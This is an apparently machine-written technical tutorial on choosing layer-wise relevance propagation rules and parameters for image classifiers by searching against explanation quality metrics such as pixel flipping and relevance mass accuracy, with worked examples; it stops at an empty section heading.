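# Tuning Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Settings Against Explanation Quality Metrics

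## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes and which settings it leaves open

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It takes that output, such as the network's score for the class "rooster" on one photograph, and divides it among the photograph's pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel counts toward the class and negative if it counts against it. A heatmap shows these values as an image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, and later work extended it to recurrent networks and transformers.

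LRP is a family of methods. For every layer, the user must choose a propagation rule, which is the formula that layer uses to pass relevance back to the layer before it. Most rules also contain a number that the user must set. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration, and two configurations can produce very different heatmaps of the same output. Practitioners long chose configurations by convention and by judging the heatmaps visually. Since 2022, several groups have instead searched automatically for the configuration that scores best on a numerical measure of explanation quality, which raises the question of whether a tuned heatmap describes the network better or only scores better.

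### The backward pass

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Neuron $k$ multiplies the activation $a_j$ of each neuron $j$ in the previous layer by a weight $w_{jk}$, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. Most image classifiers then apply a ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero, and the result is the activation of neuron $k$. The product $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ is the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$.

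LRP uses the same connections in reverse. The user picks an output, usually the score of the predicted class, and that score becomes the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. A neuron that fed several others adds up the portions it gets from all of them:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

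The procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. It needs no sampling and takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass, so a graphics processor can compute hundreds of heatmaps per second, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. This speed makes it practical to try thousands of configurations.

For any one neuron $k$ the fractions in the formula add up to 1, so the neuron passes back exactly as much relevance as it received. The same holds at every layer, and the relevance of all the pixels therefore adds up to the output:

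$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R_i$$

This is the conservation property. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) likens it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. Real networks conserve relevance only approximately, because the biases absorb some of it before it reaches the pixels.

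Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different formulas can satisfy, and conservation alone does not guarantee a good one. In their example of a bad formula, a neuron divides its relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This conserves the total relevance, but every input gets relevance of the same sign as the output, including the inputs that pulled the output down. A sensible rule therefore has to meet further requirements, and the rules in common use meet them in different ways.

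### Four rules applied to one neuron

Suppose a neuron has no bias and three inputs that contribute 4, −3 and 1, for a total of 2. It also has a relevance of 2 to pass back.

The basic formula above is LRP-0. It gives each input its contribution divided by 2 and multiplied by 2, which is (4, −3, 1). The weakness of LRP-0 lies in the denominator. Had the third contribution been −0.99, the sum would have been 0.01, and the first input would have received 400 times the neuron's relevance. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues added a stabilizer ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum $z_k = \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}$:

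$$\text{LRP-}\varepsilon:\quad R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

With ε = 0.5, the denominator grows from 2 to 2.5 and the inputs get relevance scores of 3.2, −2.4 and 0.8. These add up to 1.6, and ε absorbs the other 0.4. A very large ε absorbs almost all of the relevance.

Within this one neuron, ε multiplies all three values by 0.8, which leaves their order unchanged. Across a layer, however, ε can reorder the pixels because the multiplier, $|z_k|/(|z_k|+\varepsilon)$, depends on the neuron. It is close to 1 for a neuron with a large sum and close to 0 for a neuron whose contributions nearly cancel, so ε suppresses neurons with weak net contributions. For example, a second neuron might have contributions 6 and −5.5, a sum of 0.5 and relevance 0.5. Under LRP-0 its first input gets 6, more than the 4 that the first input of the other neuron gets.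 With ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5, so the input gets 3 and ranks below the other's 3.2.

The same ε can also have different effects in different software. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) lists three variants: one adds ε unchanged, one adds it with the sign of the sum, and one first multiplies it by the root mean square of the sums in the layer. If that root mean square were 4, an ε of 0.5 would add 2 to the denominator in the example, and the first input would get 2 instead of 3.2.

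The other two rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. LRP-γ raises the weight of the positive ones. Writing $w^+$ for the positive part of a weight, which is zero when the weight is negative, the rule is:

$$\text{LRP-}\gamma:\quad R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k$$

The formula favors positive contributions only if the activations are not negative. A ReLU guarantees this inside the network, but pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, so the first layer usually gets its own rule. With γ = 0 the formula reduces to LRP-0. With γ = 1 the positive contributions count double, so the three terms become 8, −3 and 2, with sum 7. The inputs then get relevances of about (2.29, −0.86, 0.57). As γ goes to infinity, the relevance shares of the negative contributions shrink to zero and the result tends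 to (1.6, 0, 0.4).

The alpha-beta rule splits the contributions into a positive and a negative group and divides relevance separately within each:

$$\text{alpha-beta}:\quad R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule coincides with the infinite-γ limit. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive group gets 4, the negative group gets −2, and the inputs get (3.2, −2, 0.8). Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the one here.

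| Setting | Input 1 (contributes 4) | Input 2 (contributes −3) | Input 3 (contributes 1) | Sum | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2.29 | −0.86 | 0.57 | 2 | 3.71 |
| LRP-γ, γ → ∞ | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2 | −2 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |

The first input gets four times as much as the third in every row, because none of these rules changes the proportions among a neuron's positive inputs or among its negative ones. A setting only sets one multiplier for each group. Under the alpha-beta rule, the negative group always gets −β times the neuron's relevance, however small its contributions. If the −3 in the example were −0.01, that input would still get −2 with α = 2 and β = 1, but it would get about −0.002 under LRP-γ with γ = 1.

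The last column matters because the effect compounds from layer to layer. Under LRP-0, a neuron with relevance 2 sends out 5 units of positive and 3 of negative relevance, and the neurons that receive them can do the same again. A larger γ reduces this effect. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) derives that every input's share shrinks in magnitude as γ grows, as it does in the table. For the alpha-beta rule, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, proved an upper bound on the total positive relevance after $t$ layers, as a multiple of the starting relevance. The bound is 1 at any depth when β = 0 and $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ when β > 0, which is 524,288 for β = 1 and ten layers. Real heatmaps may stay far below this bound, but it gives an idea of how much more relevance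 can grow with β = 1 than with β = 0.

### Composites and the number of configurations

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems this causes. In a ReLU network, using LRP-0 in every layer gives the same heatmap as Gradient×Input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. In deep networks, this heatmap is noisy. Using the alpha-beta rule in every layer gives a clean heatmap, but one that hardly depends on the class being explained. On a picture of a cat and a dog, for example, the rule with α = 1 highlighted much the same areas for VGG-16's "Tiger Cat" score as for its "Bernese Mountain Dog" score.

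The usual remedy is a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues found that papers commonly use LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers below them, and often a flat rule at the input, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs. The number of layers that get the flat rule is also a setting. For an image of a cat, the heatmap shows details of the fur when no layer uses the flat rule, but only the rough region where the cat is when the whole convolutional stack uses it.

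Samek and colleagues give reasons for using different rules in different layers. Near the output, ε removes the noise of weakly driven neurons. In the many stacked convolutional layers, it is hard to identify each pixel's separate positive or negative effect, so they consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, which can be done by favoring positive contributions. These reasons help choose the kind of rule but do not determine the numerical settings. Bermúdez Schettino compares two ready-made composites for VGG-16 that both start from a special rule at the pixels. One uses LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 in layers 1 to 16, LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 in layers 17 to 30, and LRP-0 from there to the output. The other uses only LRP-γ after the pixel layer and lowers γ in steps from 0.5 through 0.25 and 0.1 to 0 as the layers approach the output. Both follow the general advice, but they differ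 in layers 2 to 10 and 17 to 30.

The advice has exceptions. Samek and colleagues note that LRP-ε worked well on a convolutional network for text, and that α = 1, β = 0 suited a network for answering questions about images, although it tends to be too unselective on ordinary image classifiers. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, write that nobody has rigorously validated the intuitions behind the layer-by-layer heuristics. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already measured how much relevance several composites place on the annotated object, and their results favored composites over uniform rules. These results provide little evidence about which parameter values to use, because the study compared only a handful of presets and tried α only at 1 and 2. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes the need to adjust γ, ε, α and β, or to mix rules, for each dataset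 as the main issue with these methods.

Another setting is whether to canonize the network before applying any rule. Canonization removes layers that LRP handles badly without changing the function the network computes, most often by merging batch normalization, which rescales and shifts activations, into the neighboring linear layer. Because LRP propagates relevance through the individual layers, two versions of a network with identical outputs can yield different heatmaps.

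If a user sets $L$ layers or groups of layers separately and considers $m$ values for each, there are $m^L$ configurations. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) kept the number manageable by dividing the network VGG-13 into four groups of layers and allowing six values of γ in each. That makes $6^4$ = 1,296 configurations, or 2,592 with and without canonization, and they scored all of them. If they had given each of the network's ten convolutional and three fully connected layers its own γ, there would have been $6^{13}$, or about 13 billion, configurations, and scoring one per second would have taken about 400 years. Even this count keeps the rule fixed and includes only six values of γ, which is continuous. Zhang and colleagues wanted a separate value for every layer, so they used an evolutionary search that samples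 the possible configurations.

Theory only slightly narrows the choice of settings. Samek and colleagues show that LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ each amount to a linear approximation of the neuron around some reference input. For LRP-ε, the reference is the actual input scaled by δ = ε/(a_k + ε), where a_k is the neuron's activation. In the example, δ is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, and the rule passes back the remaining 80% of each contribution. LRP-0 puts the reference at zero, far from the actual input, and they argue that a closer reference gives a better explanation. This supports using some positive ε, but not the closest possible reference, because as ε grows, the reference approaches the actual input and the relevance passed back falls toward zero.

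Conservation does not determine the choice of γ either. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, points out that conservation holds for every value of γ, so the choice trades the visual quality of the heatmap against the balance of positive and negative relevance. The method uses γ = 0.25 throughout, and its developers tuned nothing else. Samek and colleagues suggest that where an objective assessment of explanation quality exists, users can try various rules and values and keep the best. The settings they keep then depend on the standard used to assess quality.

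## Choosing the score to optimize

A search compares configurations by the scores that an explanation quality metric gives their heatmaps. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so a metric instead measures a property that a correct heatmap should have. Researchers disagree about which property matters most. Pahde and colleagues scored configurations on five properties: faithfulness, localization, sparseness, robustness to small changes in the image, and dependence on the class being explained.

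### Scores that replace parts of the image

Pixel flipping estimates faithfulness by removing the pixels that the heatmap marks as important. The user sorts the pixels by relevance and replaces them one at a time, most relevant first, with an uninformative value such as gray. After each replacement, the user runs the network again and records its output for the original class. If the network relies on the pixels ranked highest, this output falls quickly. Region perturbation does the same with patches of pixels. Many papers call both methods pixel flipping.

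The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses the recorded outputs into one number:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacement steps, and $L$ is the number of steps. The score of a configuration is the average over many images.

Suppose two configurations give different heatmaps of one image, and the user replaces three patches in the order each heatmap gives. With the first heatmap, the outputs are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and their mean is 0.425. With the second heatmap, the outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, so the drops are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and their mean is 0.30. Both outputs end at 0.2, but the first heatmap scores higher because its output falls sooner.

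Some papers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead, where lower is better. With equal steps, AUC is essentially the mean output, which is 0.475 and 0.6 in the example. AOPC equals the starting output minus that mean. Since the starting output is the same for every configuration, the same configuration is best under both scores when they are computed on the same images and steps.

AOPC depends only on the order in which a heatmap ranks the patches. Faithfulness correlation also tests the sizes of the relevance values. The user draws a random set $S$ of pixels, replaces all of them at once, and notes the total relevance of the set and the drop in the output. After many draws, the score is the correlation between the two:

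$$\text{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\right)$$

This score reaches 1 if the drop grows linearly with the relevance removed, but it fails if the output hardly changes. In their supplement, Pahde and colleagues report values between 0.03 and 0.09 for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs, and 0.0 for every configuration they tried on EfficientNet-B4. They found that the zeros occurred because replacing pixels did not affect that network's outputs. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, they replaced more of each image, and EfficientNet-B4 still scored 0.0 for every configuration. A search on this score could not have distinguished between these configurations. AOPC did separate them on ImageNet, with values from 0.13 to 0.24.

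### Scores that need an annotated object

Localization scores compare the heatmap with a region $G$ that the dataset marks as the object. If the region contains $K$ pixels, relevance rank accuracy (RRA) takes the $K$ most relevant pixels of the image and counts what fraction of the region they cover. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the relevance inside the region divided by the total:

$$\text{RRA} = \frac{|P_{\text{top-}K} \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

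Both reward heatmaps that concentrate on the object, whether or not the network does.

What counts as a good RRA depends strongly on the size of the region. A random heatmap has an expected RRA equal to the region's share of the image, so it gets about 0.6 if a bounding box fills 60% of the image. For VGG-16 with the same composite, Pahde and colleagues measured an RRA of 0.69 on ImageNet with bounding boxes and 0.46 on Pascal VOC with object outlines. Region size probably explains part of this gap.

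RMA looks like a percentage but can exceed 1. Take a neuron with three input pixels that contribute 5, 1 and −2, and suppose only the first pixel lies on the object. LRP-0 passes back exactly these values if the neuron's relevance is 4, and RMA is 5/4 = 1.25. The negative relevance outside the object has made the total smaller than the part inside it. With γ = 1 the terms become 10, 2 and −2, and RMA falls to 10/10 = 1. As γ goes to infinity the negative share vanishes and RMA tends to 5/6. If the pixel that contributes −2 lies on the object instead, RMA moves the other way:

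| γ | RMA, negative pixel outside the object | RMA, negative pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| → ∞ | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The order of the pixels is the same in every row, so RRA stays at 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, whatever the value of γ. A search on RMA therefore responds directly to how much negative relevance γ leaves in the map. RMA also becomes unstable when positive and negative relevance nearly cancel. With 5 inside the object and −4.9 outside, RMA is 50, and one such image can dominate an average over hundreds. Setting negative values to zero before computing RMA keeps it between 0 and 1. Pahde and colleagues did this for a network that answers questions about images, but kept the negative values on ImageNet.

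### Scores computed from heatmaps alone

The remaining scores use neither the network's reaction to an altered image nor an annotation. Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, applied to the absolute relevance values. With the $n$ values sorted from smallest to largest, it is:

$$\text{Sparseness} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,|R_{(i)}|}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_{(i)}|}$$

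The Gini index measures how sparse a heatmap is. It is 0 for four pixels with equal relevance and 0.75 when one of the four has all the relevance. The maximum for $n$ pixels is $1 - 1/n$, which is close to 1 for a real image. Sparse heatmaps are easier to read, but they can be wrong. When Pahde and colleagues applied the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 throughout DenseNet-121, the heatmaps were sparser before canonization than after it (0.66 against 0.62), but the AOPC before canonization was only half as high (0.15 against 0.31). The sparser maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little effect on the output.

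Average sensitivity measures robustness. The user adds small random noise $\delta_n$ to the image $N$ times, computes a new heatmap each time, and averages the distance to the original one:

$$\text{AvgSens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert R(x + \delta_n) - R(x) \rVert$$

A lower score is better. The distance depends on the scale of the heatmap, and a large ε in LRP absorbs relevance and shrinks every value. Without a correction, a search could therefore improve the score just by raising ε. Pahde and colleagues remove the difference in scale by first dividing each heatmap by the square root of its mean squared value.

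The random logit test compares the heatmap for the explained class $c$ with the heatmap for another class $c'$ drawn at random:

$$\text{RL} = \operatorname{sim}\left(R^{(c)}, R^{(c')}\right)$$

Some descriptions, including the one by Pahde and colleagues, call this score a distance, but they treat low values as better, which makes sense only for a similarity. A value of 1 means that the heatmap does not depend on the class. VGG-16 got 1.00 with α = 1 in every layer, which fits the nearly identical cat and dog heatmaps that Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found. The score can also get worse even when localization improves. With α = 2 in the convolutional layers of VGG-16, canonization raised RMA from 0.65 to 0.77 and the similarity from 0.59 to 0.66. Pahde and colleagues explain that heatmaps focused on the same object resemble each other more, whichever class they explain.

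None of these three scores can serve as the only target. A method that marked the same single pixel in every image would get nearly perfect sparseness and perfect sensitivity. The random logit test would give this method a poor score, but it would give a good score to one that generated new random noise for each class.

### The settings inside each score

Every score that alters the image requires the user to choose what replaces the removed pixels. Common choices are black, gray, the average color of the dataset, random values, a blurred version of the image, and inpainting, which fills the gap from its surroundings. Each can fail to remove information. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, note that replacing pixels with zero may do nothing on images with a black background. Filling each segment with its own average color hides less than using one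 fixed color everywhere, according to *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020). The problem gets worse with many small segments, because a small segment often already has nearly one color.

Networks also differ in how much their output changes when parts of an image are replaced. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) replaced image patches in random order and measured how much of the original output survived on average for two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. The network trained on heavily altered images still recognized the object with confidence when constant-colored patches covered much of the picture, while the other did not. Across their tests, the replacement method caused the most variation in the surviving output (an interquartile range of 0.188), followed by the number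 of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the patches (0.037).

Replacing single pixels takes many runs of the network and can change its prediction the way adversarial examples do, but large patches give a coarse curve. Bermúdez Schettino used patches of 8×8 pixels, which makes 784 patches for a 224×224 image. In signed heatmaps, positive and negative relevances cancel within a patch, so the effect of patch size also depends on γ. For example, a patch with relevances 10 and −9 ranks below one with 2 and 0, but ranks above it once a large γ has suppressed the −9.

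The user must also decide when to stop replacing patches, because the stopping point can change which heatmap scores higher. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) found that the pixel flipping curve for Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image, fell by far the most steeply at first but levelled off later. If one heatmap gives outputs of 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the first has the higher AOPC after one step (0.25 against 0.15) but the lower one after three (0.375 against 0.45). Bermúdez Schettino replaced few patches per step at first and more later, to follow the part of the curve where the output changes fastest.

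The order of removal is another choice. With most relevant first (MoRF), a heatmap scores better if the output falls early. With least relevant first (LRF), a good heatmap should keep the output high for as long as possible, so low AOPC and high AUC are better. If the heatmap is signed, LRF first removes the most negative pixels, which supposedly count against the class.

Two further settings, pooling and normalization, concern the heatmap itself. LRP gives each pixel of a color image three relevance values, which the user must pool into one. If one pixel has values 3, −2 and −1 and another has 1, 1 and 0, their sums are 0 and 2, so the second pixel ranks higher. Pahde and colleagues also used the sum of the squared positive values, which gives 9 and 2, and the largest absolute value, which gives 3 and 1. Both rank the first pixel higher. Normalization is harmless to most scores if it only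 divides all values by a positive number. If it also subtracts the mean, the order of the pixels stays the same, but the total relevance becomes zero, so RMA is undefined.

### How far the settings change the ranking

Most of the evidence comes from comparing explanation methods rather than LRP configurations, but one early study comes close to doing both. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs, and scored four methods on all 10,000 test images. One was Gradient×Input, which matches LRP-0 on their network, and another was deep Taylor decomposition, which usually applies the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to hidden ReLU layers. They added an edge detector that ignores the network.

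In MoRF order, Gradient×Input ranked first when Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the dataset average, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, ranked first when they used random colors. In LRF order, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking: the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient×Input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. Overwriting uniform areas, which have low relevance in edge-like maps, removes little information. The network was also more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output on them. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, the methods with negative relevance did better than random in LRF order. The effect of negative relevance matters for tuning because γ controls how much of it survives, and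 Bermúdez Schettino also found different best values of γ for the two orders.

The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured how consistently each score ranked the methods across images using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A configuration with the best average can therefore score worse than others on many individual images, and a search needs enough images to give a stable average. The study covers only one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

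Wickstrøm and colleagues showed that a small change to the metric's settings can change which explanation method scores best. On a small network for handwritten digits, they scored LRP, Saliency (the size of the gradient at each pixel) and KernelSHAP by the area under the curve, where lower is better. LRP came last when the replacement was random noise (25.19, against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 20.23 for Saliency) but first when it was blurring (19.31, against 22.96 for Saliency and 24.87 for KernelSHAP). They then searched 18 combinations of patch size, replacement and normalization for the one that most favored a given method. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Saliency won every comparison they printed, but it must have lost under some of the 18 combinations, because its average rank across them was worse than LRP's.

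Blücher and colleagues offer an explanation and a partial remedy. They combined four patch counts, five replacement methods and two networks into 40 versions of pixel flipping and ranked several standard methods, including LRP, with each. MoRF order produced 17 different rankings and LRF order 23. The reason lies in how much room each order leaves for differences. Suppose that replacing patches at random gives an average output of 0.2. A perfect heatmap can then lower the MoRF average by at most 0.2, but can raise the LRF average by up to 0.8. If random replacement gives 0.8, the two limits change places. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

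$$\text{SRG} = \text{AUC}_{\text{LRF}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{MoRF}}$$

This symmetric relevance gain (SRG) has the same maximum, 1, whatever the replacement. It reduced the number of different rankings produced by the 40 versions to 7, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighboring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's own score across the versions was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 in MoRF order and 0.0128 in LRF order. These results come from 100 ImageNet images, and versions that agree may still be wrong. SRG requires a second curve, but it removes a known source of arbitrary results.

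Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, compared the reliability of ten scores. They reasoned that a score should stay nearly the same when tiny changes to the image or the weights don't alter the prediction, and should react when large changes do. On their combined measure, which runs from 0 to 1, pixel flipping got 0.698 on ImageNet, sparseness 0.636, the random logit test 0.604, relevance mass accuracy 0.580 and faithfulness correlation 0.480.

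One component of the measure is how often a method keeps its rank after a tiny change. Under faithfulness correlation, methods kept their rank about as often as expected by chance. The score was 0.342 when the image changed and 0.329 when the weights changed, while randomly shuffling the ranks of the three methods compared would give 0.333. Pixel flipping scored 0.707 and 0.719. Such a test can show that a score is inconsistent, but as Hedström and colleagues stress, it cannot establish that a consistent score measures the intended property.

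Later comparisons differ on how stable rankings are. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks one method 2nd by faithfulness correlation, 3rd by region perturbation and 16th by pixel flipping, although the last two are nearly the same procedure. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that process documents, rankings by faithfulness correlation stayed very similar whether the test altered 20, 40 or 60% of the features. Many of the differences between methods were also too small to be statistically significant. The amount of input altered may therefore matter less than what replaces it.

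### Matching the score to the purpose

Pixel flipping is the best supported of these scores for finding out which parts of an image a network uses, preferably with both flipping orders combined as SRG. Blücher and colleagues found that SRG gives consistent rankings even with inpainting that takes little compute, whereas MoRF was trustworthy only when a diffusion model filled in the removed regions. Computing time matters in a search over thousands of configurations. In Bermúdez Schettino's experiments, computing the LRP heatmaps took about 4 seconds and pixel flipping took about 5 minutes. A user who will look only at the few most relevant regions has reason to prefer MoRF with a small number of steps, since the rest of the ranking doesn't matter for that use.

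Faithfulness correlation suits a user who wants to read relevance values as amounts, for example to compare how much two objects contributed. Given its record, it needs a preliminary check that replacing pixels changes the network's output and that repeated runs rank a few standard configurations similarly. Localization scores suit tasks in which the network must use the marked object to answer correctly, as in artificial images designed to require it. On ordinary photographs, a network may rely on the background, and a faithful heatmap should then score badly. For localization with signed relevance, RRA is safer than RMA.

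Sparseness, sensitivity and the random logit test work better as limits than as targets. For instance, a user might maximize SRG among the configurations whose heatmaps for different classes have a similarity below 0.7. This limit is another setting to fix in advance. The type of data can also affect the choice of score. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined ten scores on aerial and satellite images because scores developed for ordinary photographs may not suit such images.

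The user should settle the score, its settings and the images before the search begins, so that the results can't influence the choice. With the 18 versions of the score from Wickstrøm and colleagues, a single grid of configurations could have up to 18 winners. Picking a version after looking at all the winning heatmaps would mean choosing by eye again. A small trial on standard presets can show beforehand whether the versions disagree. If they do, Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the candidates under every reasonable version and averaging the ranks. This multiplies the scoring computation by the number of versions, so it is more practical for a shortlist than for the whole grid.

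## Grid search over layer groups

Once a user has chosen a score, the simplest search is a grid search, which scores every combination of a few values for each setting and keeps the best one. Kohlbrenner and colleagues laid the groundwork in 2019, when they were the first to measure the effects of LRP settings, which practitioners had previously judged by eye. Their results already show how tuning one setting at a time can fail.

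Their score takes the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box and divides it by the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform heatmap gets 1. To check that this made sense for their networks, they covered either the object or the background with the average color. Covering the object lowered the output more, especially when the object was small. They then scored four composites on about 10,000 Pascal VOC photographs with a network called CaffeNet. All four used the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, but they differed in α and in whether the input layer got the flat rule:

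| | Without flat rule | With flat rule at the input |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 2.66 | 2.60 |
| α = 2 | 2.48 | 2.72 |

A user who starts with a score of 2.66 and changes one setting at a time would reject both changes, because each alone lowers the score. A search over all combinations finds the best result, which requires both changes.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues concluded that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its parameters. This holds on Pascal VOC, where the best uniform rule, LRP-0, reached only 2.13. It is less clear for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The uniform alpha-beta rule with α = 2 scored at least 1.702 (two rows of the results have its name), and the composite with α = 1 scored 1.704. The composite with α = 2 and the flat rule scored 1.902, so the composite's parameter values also mattered on this network.

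### Setting up the grid

The user canonizes the network first, because canonization changes the numbers on which γ and ε act. Batch normalization takes the sum that a convolution computes, subtracts a mean $\mu$, multiplies by a scale $s$ and adds a shift $t$. All three are constants after training, so a single layer can do the same work:

$$s\Big(\sum_j a_j w_j + b - \mu\Big) + t = \sum_j a_j\,(s\,w_j) + \big(s(b-\mu) + t\big)$$

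If $\mu$ = 1.5, $s$ = 2, and $b$ and $t$ are zero, the neuron with contributions 4, −3 and 1 has an output of 1. In the merged layer, the contributions are 8, −6 and 2, and the bias is −3. If the neuron has a relevance of 1 and ε is 0.5, the first input gets 8/1.5, or about 5.3. If the software keeps the two layers separate and passes relevance through the normalization unchanged, that input gets 4/2.5, or 1.6. A value of ε tuned on one version therefore has a different effect on the other.

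Merging is this simple when the normalization directly follows the convolution, as in VGG networks. Pahde and colleagues show that when the normalization comes before a convolution that pads the image border, the merged bias varies with position, so an ordinary convolutional layer cannot store it. In either case, the user should confirm that the merged network gives the same outputs as the original.

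Next the user divides the layers into groups by depth and gives each group one value. Every layer left out of the search keeps a fixed value, and the results hold only for that value. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning neural networks, makes this point about fixed settings in general and recommends fixing a setting only when the resulting limit on the conclusions is less of a burden than searching over it.

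The values of γ should be closer together near zero, where small changes have the largest effect. Pahde and colleagues used 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 10. For a neuron with contributions 4, −3 and 1 and relevance 2, the first input receives relevance of 4, 3.52, 3.08, 2.67, 2.29 and 1.69 at these values. The steps are similar in size, and the last value is close to the limit of 1.6 for infinite γ. But many neurons have contributions that nearly cancel. With contributions of 4 and −3.9, the positive input gets 40 times the neuron's relevance at γ = 0, 8.8 times at γ = 0.1 and exactly the neuron's relevance in the limit. Most of the change happens below 0.1, where the grid's only value is 0.

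The search range for γ must also include high enough values. Binder and colleagues found that too low a γ made heatmaps less faithful on three newer networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and the transformer SwinV2-T).

The user then explains the same set of images under every configuration and averages the scores. Using the same images lets the user compare configurations image by image, which removes variation caused by some images being easier than others. If the difference in AOPC between two configurations has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, the average difference has a standard error of 0.014 with 50 images and 0.005 with 400. When Pahde and colleagues compared three presets on the canonized VGG-16, AOPC ranged only from 0.36 to 0.39, so 50 images may be too few to rank configurations with similar scores.

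*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that automates these steps for LRP and many other explanation methods. The toolkit runs a grid search on the user's data and by default keeps the settings with the largest area between the LRF and MoRF curves, which is the idea behind SRG. In one example, using a ResNet-50 that detects liver tumors in CT images, tuning increased the share of relevance on the liver for most of the 14 methods, although the search had not used localization. The gains were largest for LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that alter the input and observe the output, so the example is weaker evidence for tuning LRP.

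### A coarse grid over the whole of VGG-13

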